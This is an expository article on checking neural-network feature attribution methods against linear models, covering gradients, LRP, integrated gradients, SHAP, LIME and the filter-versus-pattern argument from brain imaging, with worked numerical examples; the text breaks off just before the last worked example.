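# Linear models as a test of explanation methods for neural networks

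## Feature attribution and linear models

A neural network computes its output using a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it classified a photograph as a cat. Explanation methods try to identify the reasons for a network's output. Given a trained network and one input, many of them return a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number meant to measure that feature's importance to the output. For an image, software usually displays these numbers as a heatmap.

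One way to check an explanation method is to run it on a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The linear test uses linear models, which multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that a linear model is a simple neural network, and argued that a method for explaining neural networks should at least be right for linear models.

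### Why an explanation is hard to check

Explanations of a network's predictions are hard to check because there is rarely a correct answer to compare them with, like the label used to check a prediction. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) give two reasons in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*: true importance scores are seldom available for real learning problems, and researchers have not agreed on what importance means.

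If the heatmap for a picture of a cat highlights the sofa, the method may have failed, or the network may really rely on sofas to detect cats. The heatmap looks the same either way. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) considered the empirical checks they could think of and found none that could distinguish a bad method from a bad model. One common check alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the network's score drops, but the score may drop only because the altered image looks like nothing in the training data. They add that this is less of a worry with linear models, where removing one feature cannot cause strange interactions with the others. Another check measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This penalises a method for highlighting context the network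 may well use, such as the leaf under a butterfly.

The remaining option is to judge heatmaps by eye. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) object in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that people then prefer whichever method matches their expectations, possibly over one that follows the network more closely. The methods also have no common aim by which to judge them. According to *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022), some came from function approximation, some from game theory, and some from a wish for clean pictures.

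### Linear models, gradients and ReLU networks

A linear model computes

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b,$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weight vector and $b$ a constant, the bias. A small example will do for everything below: two features, $w = (3, -2)$, $b = 0$ and the input $x = (2, 1)$. The output is $3 \cdot 2 - 2 \cdot 1 = 4$.

The gradient of a function is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_j$. Each one measures how fast the output changes as feature $j$ increases and the other features stay fixed. For a linear model, the derivative with respect to $x_j$ is the weight $w_j$, so a model with weights $(3, -2)$ has gradient $(3, -2)$ at every input.

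Many deep networks consist largely of linear pieces, though the networks as a whole are not linear. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each unit computes a linear function $z$ of its inputs and then outputs $\max(0, z)$. Suppose the example model is the linear function in one such unit. At $(2, 1)$, $z = 4$, so the unit outputs 4 and its gradient is $(3, -2)$, as before. At $(0, 1)$, $z = -2$, so it outputs 0 and its gradient is $(0, 0)$. The line $3x_1 = 2x_2$ divides the input space into two regions, and the unit is linear within each. A network of many units divides the space into many regions, each with its own weight vector and bias.

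A single gradient gives every weight of a linear model, but in a ReLU network it describes only the region around one input. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a local explanation carries no tangible information about a function unless one assumes that the function is simple or robust.

Covariance belongs to the data and not to the model. For two quantities $u$ and $v$ it is

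$$\mathrm{cov}[u, v] = E\big[(u - E[u])(v - E[v])\big],$$

with $E$ the average over the data. It is positive when $u$ and $v$ tend to lie above their averages together, negative when one tends to be high while the other is low, and zero when they are independent. The same weights $(3, -2)$ can operate on data whose two features rise and fall together or on data whose features are unrelated.

### The methods

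*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced gradient saliency, motivated partly by linear models. Simonyan et al. reasoned that the size of a weight in a linear model defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network has no single weight vector, so they used the gradient at the image being explained, which gives the best linear approximation to the network near that image.

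DeConvNet, from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), runs a network's operations in reverse, from one unit's activation back to the pixels, to show what input pattern caused the activation. Guided Backprop, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), is a similar method. Both treat the linear parts of a network exactly as the gradient computation does and differ from it only at the ReLUs. The gradient computation blocks the backward signal wherever a ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass. DeConvNet blocks it wherever the backward signal is negative. Guided Backprop, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes it, blocks it in either case.

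Input times gradient multiplies each entry of the gradient by the value of the corresponding feature. This also extends a habit from linear models. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that practitioners regularly debug linear models by looking at each coefficient multiplied by its feature value.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the output value and redistributes it backward through the network one layer at a time, keeping the total constant. Its basic rule divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to weight times activation.

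Several methods need a baseline, a reference input against which they measure each feature's contribution. For image networks, this is often a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline on the grounds that people assign blame to a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between its input and baseline values. Occlusion, a cruder method, sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls.

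*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME samples inputs near the one being explained, collects the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. The simple model is usually linear, in which case its coefficients are the explanation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

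### What they return on a linear model

For the example model, the gradient is the weight vector, $(3, -2)$. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues show absolute values, so they would show it as $(3, 2)$. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop differ from the gradient only in how they handle ReLUs. A purely linear model has no ReLUs, so both methods reduce to the gradient, as Kindermans and colleagues note. None of these results depends on the input, so they are the same at $(2, 1)$ and $(200, 1)$.

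Input times gradient gives $(3 \cdot 2, -2 \cdot 1) = (6, -2)$, which adds up to the output, 4. Occlusion with a zero baseline gives the same attributions. Setting the first feature to zero lowers the output from 4 to $-2$, so its attribution is 6, and setting the second to zero raises the output from 4 to 6, so its attribution is $-2$. LRP's basic rule divides the output of 4 between the features in shares of $6/4$ and $-2/4$, which again gives $(6, -2)$.

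Weights and contributions can rank the features of a linear model in opposite orders. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The weights are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, since a dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. To explain where the final capital comes from, we need the contributions. If someone puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final \$115,000.

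The result for integrated gradients follows from the definition. With baseline $x'$, the attribution to feature $j$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt.$$

In a linear model the derivative under the integral equals $w_j$ at every point of the path. The integral of a constant from 0 to 1 is that constant, and so

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = w_j(x_j - x'_j).$$

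With the baseline $x' = (0, 0)$, the attributions are $(6, -2)$. With $x' = (1, 1)$, they are $(3, 0)$, where the second is zero because that feature equals its baseline value. These attributions add up to $4 - 1 = 3$, the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline.

Wilming and colleagues give a different formula for the linear case, of the form $\tfrac{1}{2}w_j(x_j^2 - x_j'^2)$. It does not follow from the definition, which they quote correctly. Squares would appear if the derivative grew in proportion to the feature, as it does for a quadratic function. In the example, with a zero baseline, the squared formula gives $(6, -1)$, which adds up to 5 although the output is 4. Their argument requires only that a certain feature receive a nonzero attribution, which the correct formula also gives if the feature differs from its baseline value.

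SHAP replaces the baseline with the average of the data. If the features are independent, learning the value of feature $j$ changes the expected output by $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ regardless of which other features are already known, so every order of learning the features gives the same attributions. With feature averages of $(1, 1)$, the attributions are again $(3, 0)$. Lundberg and Lee also give this formula, but their base value, $b$, is correct only when the weighted averages $w_jE[x_j]$ sum to zero. In general, the base value is the average output, $b + \sum_j w_jE[x_j]$. Here it is 1, and adding the attributions gives the model's output, $1 + 3 + 0 = 4$.

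When features are dependent, their covariance can change the attributions. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, distinguishes a version of SHAP that averages over the missing features as if they were unrelated to the known ones from a version that conditions on the known ones. The simple formula holds for the second version only if the features are independent. Suppose both features are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. Given only $x_1 = 2$, the expected value of $x_2$ is 1 and the expected output is 4. Given only $x_2 = 1$, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.5 and the expected output is $-0.5$. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be revealed gives the first feature $(4 + 4.5)/2 = 4.25$ and the second $(-0.5 + 0)/2 = -0.25$. These attributions still sum to 4, but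 they differ from the $(6, -2)$ that the simple formula gives.

LIME can recover either a linear model's weights, up to scaling, or each weight multiplied by its input value, depending on how it represents the input. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear function are proportional to the gradient, and warned that badly chosen parameters can make it miss important features. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they extended the analysis to the default version for tables, which also gives explanations proportional to the weights and ignores features that the function does not use. For text, however, LIME switches words on and off. If the two features are word counts, "on" means the original count and "off" means zero, so the model's output is exactly $6z_1 - 2z_2$ in the switches $z_1$ and $z_2$. A linear fit without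 a penalty on its coefficients recovers $(6, -2)$.

| Method | Result on a linear model | At $x = (2, 1)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ | At $x = (2, 1)$, baseline $(1, 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backprop | $w_j$ | $(3, -2)$ | no baseline |
| LIME for tables | proportional to $w_j$ | a multiple of $(3, -2)$ | no explicit baseline |
| Input times gradient, LRP (basic rule) | $w_jx_j$ | $(6, -2)$ | baseline fixed at zero |
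| Occlusion, integrated gradients | $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$ | $(6, -2)$ | $(3, 0)$ |
| SHAP, independent features | $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$ | $(6, -2)$ if the averages are 0 | $(3, 0)$ if the averages are 1 |

### How far the agreement goes

Ancona and colleagues proved that five methods return $w_jx_j$ on a linear model with a zero baseline: input times gradient, LRP, integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT, a method similar to LRP that compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline. On such a model, the attributions to any group of features also add up to the change in output from setting the whole group to zero. They also proved that this holds for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly.

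Attributing a linear model's output to its features requires a convention for the bias. With $b = 1$, the example model outputs 5, but the weighted features sum to 4. In their linear example, Bach and colleagues split the bias equally among the features, which gives $(6.5, -1.5)$. In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) treat the bias as another input whose value is always 1. The bias then has its own attribution, and the features' attributions remain $(6, -2)$.

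Scores can also add up to the output and still misrepresent a feature's effect. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the example without a bias, the rule gives scores of $4 \cdot 6/8 = 3$ and $4 \cdot 2/8 = 1$. These add up to the output of 4, but the second feature receives a positive score even though it lowers the output.

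The choice of baseline matters more, because zero has no special meaning in many datasets. Ancona and colleagues call zero the canonical choice but concede that it is arbitrary. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the background was $-1$ and the pen stroke $1$, so a "missing" pixel was grey. Input times gradient and LRP have the zero baseline built in. Recording the data differently, for example in kelvin instead of Celsius, therefore changes their attributions even if the model's bias absorbs the shift and every prediction stays the same.

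Once the baseline is fixed, though, a linear model cannot rank the methods that measure contributions from it, because they all pass or fail the test together. The same is true of the methods that return the weights. Whether the contributions or the weights are a correct explanation is a separate question, and Kindermans and colleagues argue that neither is. Apart from conditional SHAP, every result above depends only on the weights, the input and a reference point, and would stay the same if the covariances in the data were entirely different.

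## The argument that explanations should first be right for linear models

### A warning from brain imaging

The objection to reading weights as explanations comes from brain imaging. Neuroscientists record brain activity with scalp electrodes or a scanner, and often train a linear classifier to tell from the recordings what a person was doing, such as imagining moving their left or right hand. The classifier has one weight for each measurement channel (an electrode, or a small volume of brain tissue). Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, called it a widespread misconception that a large weight is a sign that the brain region at that channel is involved in the task.

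Whether the misconception matters depends on what the classifier is for. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate has to decode the brain's state accurately, and it can use whichever channels help. But a surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where the activity comes from. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who went by the weights might remove the wrong tissue and leave behind what should have been removed.

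The weights mislead because a good classifier uses some channels only to remove noise from others. Suppose one channel picks up the brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are $(1, -1)$. The second channel gets as much weight as the first although it contains no brain signal. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, it gets twice as much. They showed how to convert the weights, using the covariances in the data, into a pattern that shows how strongly each channel expresses the signal. They also advised researchers to test sophisticated methods in realistic simulations before applying them to real data.

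*Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) applied the warning to neural networks. Sven Dähne was an author of both this paper and the earlier one. Kindermans et al. found it striking that most explanation methods for networks rely on the gradient, although neuroimaging researchers consider the gradient of a linear classifier (its weight vector) unsuitable for interpretation. In a small experiment, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units on handwritten digits with varying amounts of added noise. The heatmaps from LRP's basic rule were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased. The researchers had to judge the heatmaps largely by eye, and they ended by asking for benchmark tasks in which the relevant part of the input is known.

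A year later, Kindermans and colleagues stated the general principle in their paper on PatternNet and PatternAttribution (ICLR 2018), arguing that explanation methods "should work reliably in the limit of simplicity, the linear models". They complained that researchers demonstrated their methods on large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where it is easy to mistake an attractive heatmap for a correct one. They reported that DeConvNet, Guided Backprop and LRP all give the wrong explanation for a linear model, though people use them on networks with millions of parameters.

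### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A linear model is a neural network.
2. For a linear model, it is possible to derive the correct explanation.
3. A method for explaining neural networks in general must give the correct explanation for every neural network, including the linear ones.
4. Therefore, a method that gives an incorrect explanation for a linear model is not correct for neural networks in general.

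The first premise is true by definition, since a one-layer network with no ReLUs computes a linear function. It also holds in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested LRP and PatternNet on a linear classifier. Because these methods run only on neural networks, the classifier was built as a one-layer network in ordinary deep-learning software. Such a network isn't typical, but the argument doesn't require it to be.

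Most of the controversy is about the second premise. For the example model, the gradient gives $(3, -2)$ and input times gradient gives $(6, -2)$. If both are meant to measure the same thing, at least one is wrong, and we can know this without knowing the correct explanation. Kindermans and colleagues reject both, because the correct explanation depends on how the features vary together in the data.

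Researchers judge the same results on linear models differently. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call the proofs about SHAP and LIME on linear functions reassuring sanity checks. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list SHAP and LIME among the methods that fail, because they give importance to features with no statistical relation to the target. The two groups agree about what the methods return but disagree about what a correct explanation is. The argument is valid under either view, but which methods it refutes depends on the view chosen.

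### Four readings of the principle

"Right for linear models first" can mean several things, and they need different support.

In its most modest form, the argument uses a linear model as a counterexample. A linear model is a neural network, so if a method gets it wrong, the claim that the method explains all neural networks is false. This works only against general claims, such as the one Günther and colleagues recall being made for LIME, that it could explain the predictions of any classifier. The counterexample shows only that a method isn't right for all networks, and the method might still be right for every deep network anyone uses.

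The phrase "limit of simplicity" suggests a mathematical limit: as a network gets closer to linear, its explanation should get closer to the correct explanation for a linear model. A failure on linear models would then also count against a method on nearly linear networks. This argument requires a way to measure how far a network is from linear. It also requires that a small change in the network change both the correct explanation and the method's output only a little.

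Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove something of this kind about the methods' output. They consider every attribution method that meets three common conditions: the attributions add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the attributions respect sums and multiples of models. They also assume that changing the model's outputs by a small amount changes the attributions by at most $L$ times that amount. For a smooth function of $d$ features, each between 0 and 1, the attributions then differ from the gradient times the difference between input and baseline by at most

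$$\frac{L\,d}{2}\,M,$$

where $M$ is the function's greatest curvature (the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives). A linear function has $M = 0$, so the difference disappears. The bound is loose for images, however. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so the bound is more than 75,000 times $LM$. It also matters that the theorem measures distance from linearity by curvature. Günther and colleagues point out that a function can stay extremely close to a linear one and still have tiny, steep wiggles that make its gradient at any given point uninformative.

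A third connection between linear models and deep networks is that every unit of a deep network contains a linear model. In 2016 Kindermans and colleagues applied their model of signal and noise to single hidden units as well as to whole classifiers. If a layer-by-layer method such as DeConvNet or LRP treats one linear unit wrongly, it repeats the mistake at every layer. The final heatmap could still be right if the mistakes cancel. A method that is right for each unit is right for the network only if correct explanations of the units combine into a correct explanation of the whole. This argument doesn't apply to LIME, which doesn't use the network's units.

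The last part of the argument is the empirical claim that faults found in linear models persist in deep networks. Haufe and colleagues asserted in 2013 that nonlinear models are as hard to interpret as linear ones, and Kindermans and colleagues also held that the faults carry over. A good reason to expect this is that cancelling noise improves prediction for any kind of model, so a deep network should learn to do it too.

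In one example from Haufe and colleagues, a problem with explaining linear models is certain to persist in deep networks. The first feature is $x_1 = y - x_2$, where the target $y$ and the second feature $x_2$ are independent, so $y = x_1 + x_2$. Suppose that $y$ and $x_2$ can each take any value in some range. A network that predicts $y$ perfectly must then compute $x_1 + x_2$ throughout the region the data cover, no matter how many layers it has. Its gradient there is $(1, 1)$, so it gives $x_2$ as much weight as a linear model would, although $x_2$ on its own carries no information about $y$. This argument depends on the best predictor being linear. When it is nonlinear, we need experiments on deep networks to test whether the problem persists.

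A fix that works for linear models may not work for nonlinear ones, even when they have the same problem. Haufe and colleagues had a formula for converting linear models into patterns, but they conceded in 2013 that a similar formula would probably exist for nonlinear models only in very special cases. They suggested fitting a regression instead.

### How much a pass or a failure tells us

Suppose that 20% of explanation methods are right for deep networks, that all of these pass the linear test, and that 60% of the other methods pass it too. (These numbers are invented.) Out of 100 methods, 20 are right and pass, 48 are wrong and pass, and 32 are wrong and fail. The chance that a method is right, given that it passed, is

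$$\frac{20}{20 + 48} \approx 29\%.$$

So a pass raises the chance from 20% to 29%, and a failure lowers it to zero.

The zero comes from assuming that every method that is right for deep networks is also right for linear models. This assumption is stronger than premise 3, which is only about methods that are right in general. If 2 of the 20 good methods fail the test, then 2 of the 34 methods that fail are good, so a method that fails has about a 6% chance of being good, which is still a large drop.

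The value of a pass depends mostly on how many bad methods also pass. If only 10% of them did, a pass would raise the chance that a method is good from 20% to 71%. But the test stops being hard once people design methods to pass it, even though Haufe and colleagues list many popular methods that fail their version. PatternNet and PatternAttribution came out of the analysis of linear models, so they were bound to be right for linear models whether or not they are right for anything else. If every method, good or bad, passes by design, a pass leaves the chance at 20%. Kindermans and colleagues also relied on experiments with deep networks. In one, they degraded the image and measured the effect on the network's output, and an estimator did poorly even though it is right for linear models.

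It is even possible to pass with a method that is useless. Consider a method that ignores the network and reports the covariance between each feature and the label in the training data. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the matrix of covariances between the features. For centred data, a linear model fitted by least squares has weights $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}[x, y]$, and its pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$. Putting these together gives

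$$\Sigma_x w = \Sigma_x\Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = \mathrm{cov}[x, y].$$

The matrix cancels, so if the pattern is the correct explanation, we can find it without looking at the model. Haufe and colleagues derived this result in 2013 and also saw it in simulations. They generated 100 datasets with 64 channels each, in which the signal made up 10% of the recording and the rest was distractor and noise. The covariances with the label and the patterns they computed from trained classifiers matched the true pattern about equally well, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifiers' raw weights had correlations of only 0.44 to 0.76.

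This suits a neuroscientist, who wants to learn about the brain and uses the classifier only as a tool. But it fails as a way to explain networks. If two networks are trained on the same photographs, and one detects cats by their ears while the other detects them by the sofa they sit on, the covariances are the same for both. They would also be the same for a network with random weights. Günther and colleagues call such explanations trivial because they don't rule out any function that the network might be computing.

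This method would fail a stricter linear test. The covariances with the label match the pattern when the weights come from least squares, but generally not otherwise. We could therefore keep the data fixed, change the weights, and check whether the explanation changes as it should. But the method is easy to repair by replacing the label with the model's output, as Wilming and colleagues describe. The covariances then give the right pattern for every linear model. The repaired method still produces only one map per network, which is the same for every photograph, so it can't explain why the network classified a particular photograph as a cat.

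### Can a method claim less?

Premise 3 applies to methods for neural networks in general. A defender of LRP could reply that LRP was never meant for linear models, since the title of Bach and colleagues' paper refers to "non-linear classifier decisions."

A method that works only in complicated cases can be acceptable in principle. Stirling's formula approximates the factorial $n!$ by $\sqrt{2\pi n}\,(n/e)^n$. It is off by about 8% at $n = 1$ and by less than 1% at $n = 10$, and nobody rejects it for doing worst in the simplest case. But its relative error has been proven to shrink as $n$ grows. A defender of LRP would need a comparable reason to expect LRP's errors to shrink as networks become deeper or less linear. Without one, the claim that LRP works only on deep networks is a guess, because nobody can check its explanations of those networks.

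It is also hard to say where the narrower scope should begin. Excluding networks without ReLUs is not enough, because a network with ReLUs can compute a linear function. For any number $z$,

$$z = \max(0, z) - \max(0, -z).$$

Let $z = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. A network that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ has the same output as the linear model $z$ at every input, but Guided Backprop can give different explanations for the two. At $(0, 1)$, where $z = -2$, it returns $(3, -2)$ for the linear model. For the ReLU network it returns $(0, 0)$, because the first unit blocks the backward signal when the unit's input is negative, and the second blocks it because the signal itself is negative. If an explanation is supposed to describe the function that a network computes, these can't both be right. Restricting a method's scope to avoid the linear test therefore means excluding every network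 that computes a linear function, whatever its architecture, and presumably networks that compute nearly linear functions as well.

Even with a suitable restriction, the method would need some other case in which we know the right answer, and linear models are not the only candidates. Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from indicator functions, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. They choose an attribution for these that they find natural, and extend it to other models by adding boxes together. Boxes are a better starting point than linear functions in that sums of boxes can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, whereas sums of linear functions are always linear.

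The two starting points can lead to different answers. With one of their choices for the boxes, the attribution to a feature is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other features vary evenly between 0 and 1. For $f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ this gives

$$\big(3x_1 - 1,\; 1.5 - 2x_2\big).$$

At the input $(1, 0.5)$, the attributions are $(2, 0.5)$, while the weights are $(3, -2)$ and the contributions from a zero baseline are $(3, -1)$. Someone who trusts the answer for boxes could therefore reject the usual answers for linear models, or vice versa, so knowing that a model is simple is not enough to determine its correct explanation.

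A more promising way to claim less is to restrict the question that the method answers. If someone offers the gradient only as a measure of how the output responds to small changes in each feature, then $(3, -2)$ is exactly right for the linear model, and the method passes. This defence leaves premise 3 unchanged but changes what counts as correct in premise 2. It also means that the surgeon can no longer use the gradient to decide where to cut. Haufe and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that researchers should first define the problem a method is supposed to solve, and then judge whether it solves it. They complain that LIME's inventors never defined which features would be the correct ones to highlight, so the algorithm itself became the definition of importance. Under such a definition, no result could count against the method, for linear models or any others.

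## Filter, pattern, signal and distractor

Kindermans and colleagues decide what the correct explanation of a linear model is before they test any method. They generate the data themselves, so they know which part of each input carries information about the target.

### The toy example

Each input has two features and is the sum of two parts:

$$x = a_s\,y + a_d\,e, \qquad a_s = (1, 0), \quad a_d = (1, 1).$$

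Here $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$, where the target $y$ is a number between $-1$ and $1$, and $e$ is normally distributed noise independent of $y$. This is the earlier brain imaging example, with $e$ as the heartbeat.

The signal is $s = a_s y$, the part of the input that carries information about the target. The distractor is $d = a_d e$, which has its own structure but contains no information about $y$. The pattern $a_s$ is the direction in which the input moves when $y$ changes. If $y = 0.5$ and $e = 2$, the signal is $(0.5, 0)$, the distractor is $(2, 2)$, and the model receives only their sum, $(2.5, 2)$.

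The filter is the weight vector $w$ that recovers $y$ from this sum. The output should rise by 1 when $y$ rises by 1, so $w \cdot a_s = 1$, and it should not change when $e$ changes, so $w \cdot a_d = 0$. The first condition gives $w_1 = 1$ and the second gives $w_1 + w_2 = 0$, so $w = (1, -1)$. The output is then $(y + e) - e = y$ for every value of $e$.

Now turn the distractor to $a_d = (1, 0.5)$ and leave the signal alone. The second condition becomes $w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 0$, and the filter becomes $(1, -2)$. The second feature still contains nothing about $y$, but its weight has doubled, because the feature now picks up the distractor at half strength and the model has to multiply it by 2 to cancel the distractor in the first feature. The same two conditions give the filter for other directions:

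| Signal direction $a_s$ | Distractor direction $a_d$ | Filter $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(1, -2)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ | $(1, -1)$ |

The distractor $(-1, 1)$ gives the earlier example, in which $y = x_1 + x_2$. Both weights are 1, so even the sign of a weight does not show whether its feature contains signal or only helps to cancel a distractor. *Shared and unique brain network features* uses this example for brain scans, with head motion as the distractor.

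The first and last rows have the same filter, $w = (1, -1)$, but the second feature contains signal in the last row and not in the first. Knowing the filter is therefore not enough to tell the two cases apart. According to Haufe and colleagues, two nonzero weights imply only that at least one of the two features contains the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the filter's direction, and that changing the signal affects only the filter's length and sign. This is exactly true with two features, because only one line is perpendicular to a given distractor. With more features and a single distractor, many directions are perpendicular to it, and which one is best also depends on the signal. The filter must still be perpendicular to every distractor, so it generally differs from the pattern.

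### Recovering the pattern

The filter does not determine the pattern, so the missing information has to come from the data. Kindermans and colleagues look for an estimate of the signal of the form $a\,(w \cdot x)$, a fixed direction $a$ multiplied by the model's output. In the toy example the output equals the target, so $y$ can stand for both. If the estimate captures the whole signal, the remainder $x - ay$ should have no covariance with $y$:

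$$\mathrm{cov}[x - ay,\, y] = \mathrm{cov}[x, y] - a\,\mathrm{var}(y) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\mathrm{var}(y)}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the slope of a regression line that predicts one feature from the output. It gives the average rise in that feature when the output rises by 1. A filter instead maps the features to the output.

For a linear model, $y = w \cdot x$. The covariance of $x$ with $w \cdot x$ is $\Sigma_x w$, where $\Sigma_x$ is again the matrix of covariances between the features, and the variance of $w \cdot x$ is $w \cdot \Sigma_x w$. Substituting these gives

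$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{w \cdot \Sigma_x w}.$$

Haufe and colleagues had derived the same formula differently. They described the data as a pattern multiplied by the model's output, plus a remainder uncorrelated with that output, and proved that every linear model has exactly one such description.

To check the formula on the toy example, suppose that $y$ is spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$, which gives it a variance of $1/3$, and that $e$ has variance 1. Then $x_1$ has variance $4/3$, $x_2$ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. With $w = (1, -1)$,

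$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 4/3 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \cdot \Sigma_x w = \frac{1}{3},$$

and so $a = (1, 0)$, which is the true signal direction. With the distractor turned to $(1, 0.5)$, the variances are $4/3$ and $1/4$ and the covariance is $1/2$. The filter $(1, -2)$ then gives $\Sigma_x w = (1/3, 0)$, and the pattern is again $(1, 0)$. In the last row of the table, the same filter as in the first row gives $(2, 1)$, because the covariances are different.

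The conversion also works in reverse. Up to scaling, $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}a$, so a researcher who knows the pattern can compute the best filter for new data with a different distractor. Because the noise varies during a recording session, the filter has to vary with it, so filters are less stable than patterns. Haufe and colleagues report that recordings of one person in a single session often produce quite different filters, while the corresponding patterns change relatively little.

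Patterns can be computed from filters without any covariances when a model extracts as many independent quantities as there are features. Suppose a model with two features extracts both $y = x_1 - x_2$ and $e = x_2$. Solving these equations for the features gives $x_1 = y + e$ and $x_2 = e$. The coefficients of $y$ form its pattern, $(1, 0)$, and those of $e$ form its pattern, $(1, 1)$. A single filter is not enough because it gives only one equation for two unknowns.

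Haufe and colleagues checked filters and patterns from real recordings against the physics of the head. They used five minutes of data from 59 scalp electrodes on a person resting with closed eyes, and extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm (8 to 13 cycles per second). Electrical activity from one place in the brain spreads over the scalp smoothly and predictably, so they tested how well a single simulated source could reproduce each filter and pattern. The correlations were between 0.96 and 0.98 for the patterns and between 0.27 and 0.56 for the filters. The data came from only one person, but the gap is large, and theory predicts it.

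A closely related formula predates both papers. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (Zien, Krämer and colleagues, 2009) defines a feature's importance as the standard deviation of the model's expected output given that feature's value, as the value varies. For a linear model with normally distributed features, the importance of feature $j$ is $(\Sigma_x w)_j$ divided by the feature's standard deviation, so it is zero exactly when the feature's entry in the pattern is zero.

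The difference in scaling matters when features have different units. Zien and colleagues point out that multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 changes no prediction, but the feature then looks a tenth as important if judged by its weight. Their measure stays the same. The feature's entry in the pattern grows tenfold. That is correct if the entry describes how far the recorded feature moves, but it makes patterns a poor way to rank features measured in different units.

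### Three estimates of the signal

A pattern is one direction for the whole dataset. To explain a single prediction, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the signal $\hat{s}$ in that input and multiply each entry by the corresponding weight, which gives feature $j$ the attribution $w_j\hat{s}_j$. They show that several existing methods fit this scheme and differ only in their implicit estimate of the signal.

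LRP's basic rule and input times gradient treat the whole input as signal. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop implicitly assume that the signal lies along the filter, which gives the estimate

$$\hat{s} = \frac{w}{w \cdot w}\,(w \cdot x).$$

The third estimate is $a\,(w \cdot x)$, with the pattern in place of the filter. For a linear model, PatternNet returns this signal and PatternAttribution returns the attribution computed from it.

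At $y = 0.5$ and $e = 2$ the input is $(2.5, 2)$ and the output is $2.5 - 2 = 0.5$. The three estimates give:

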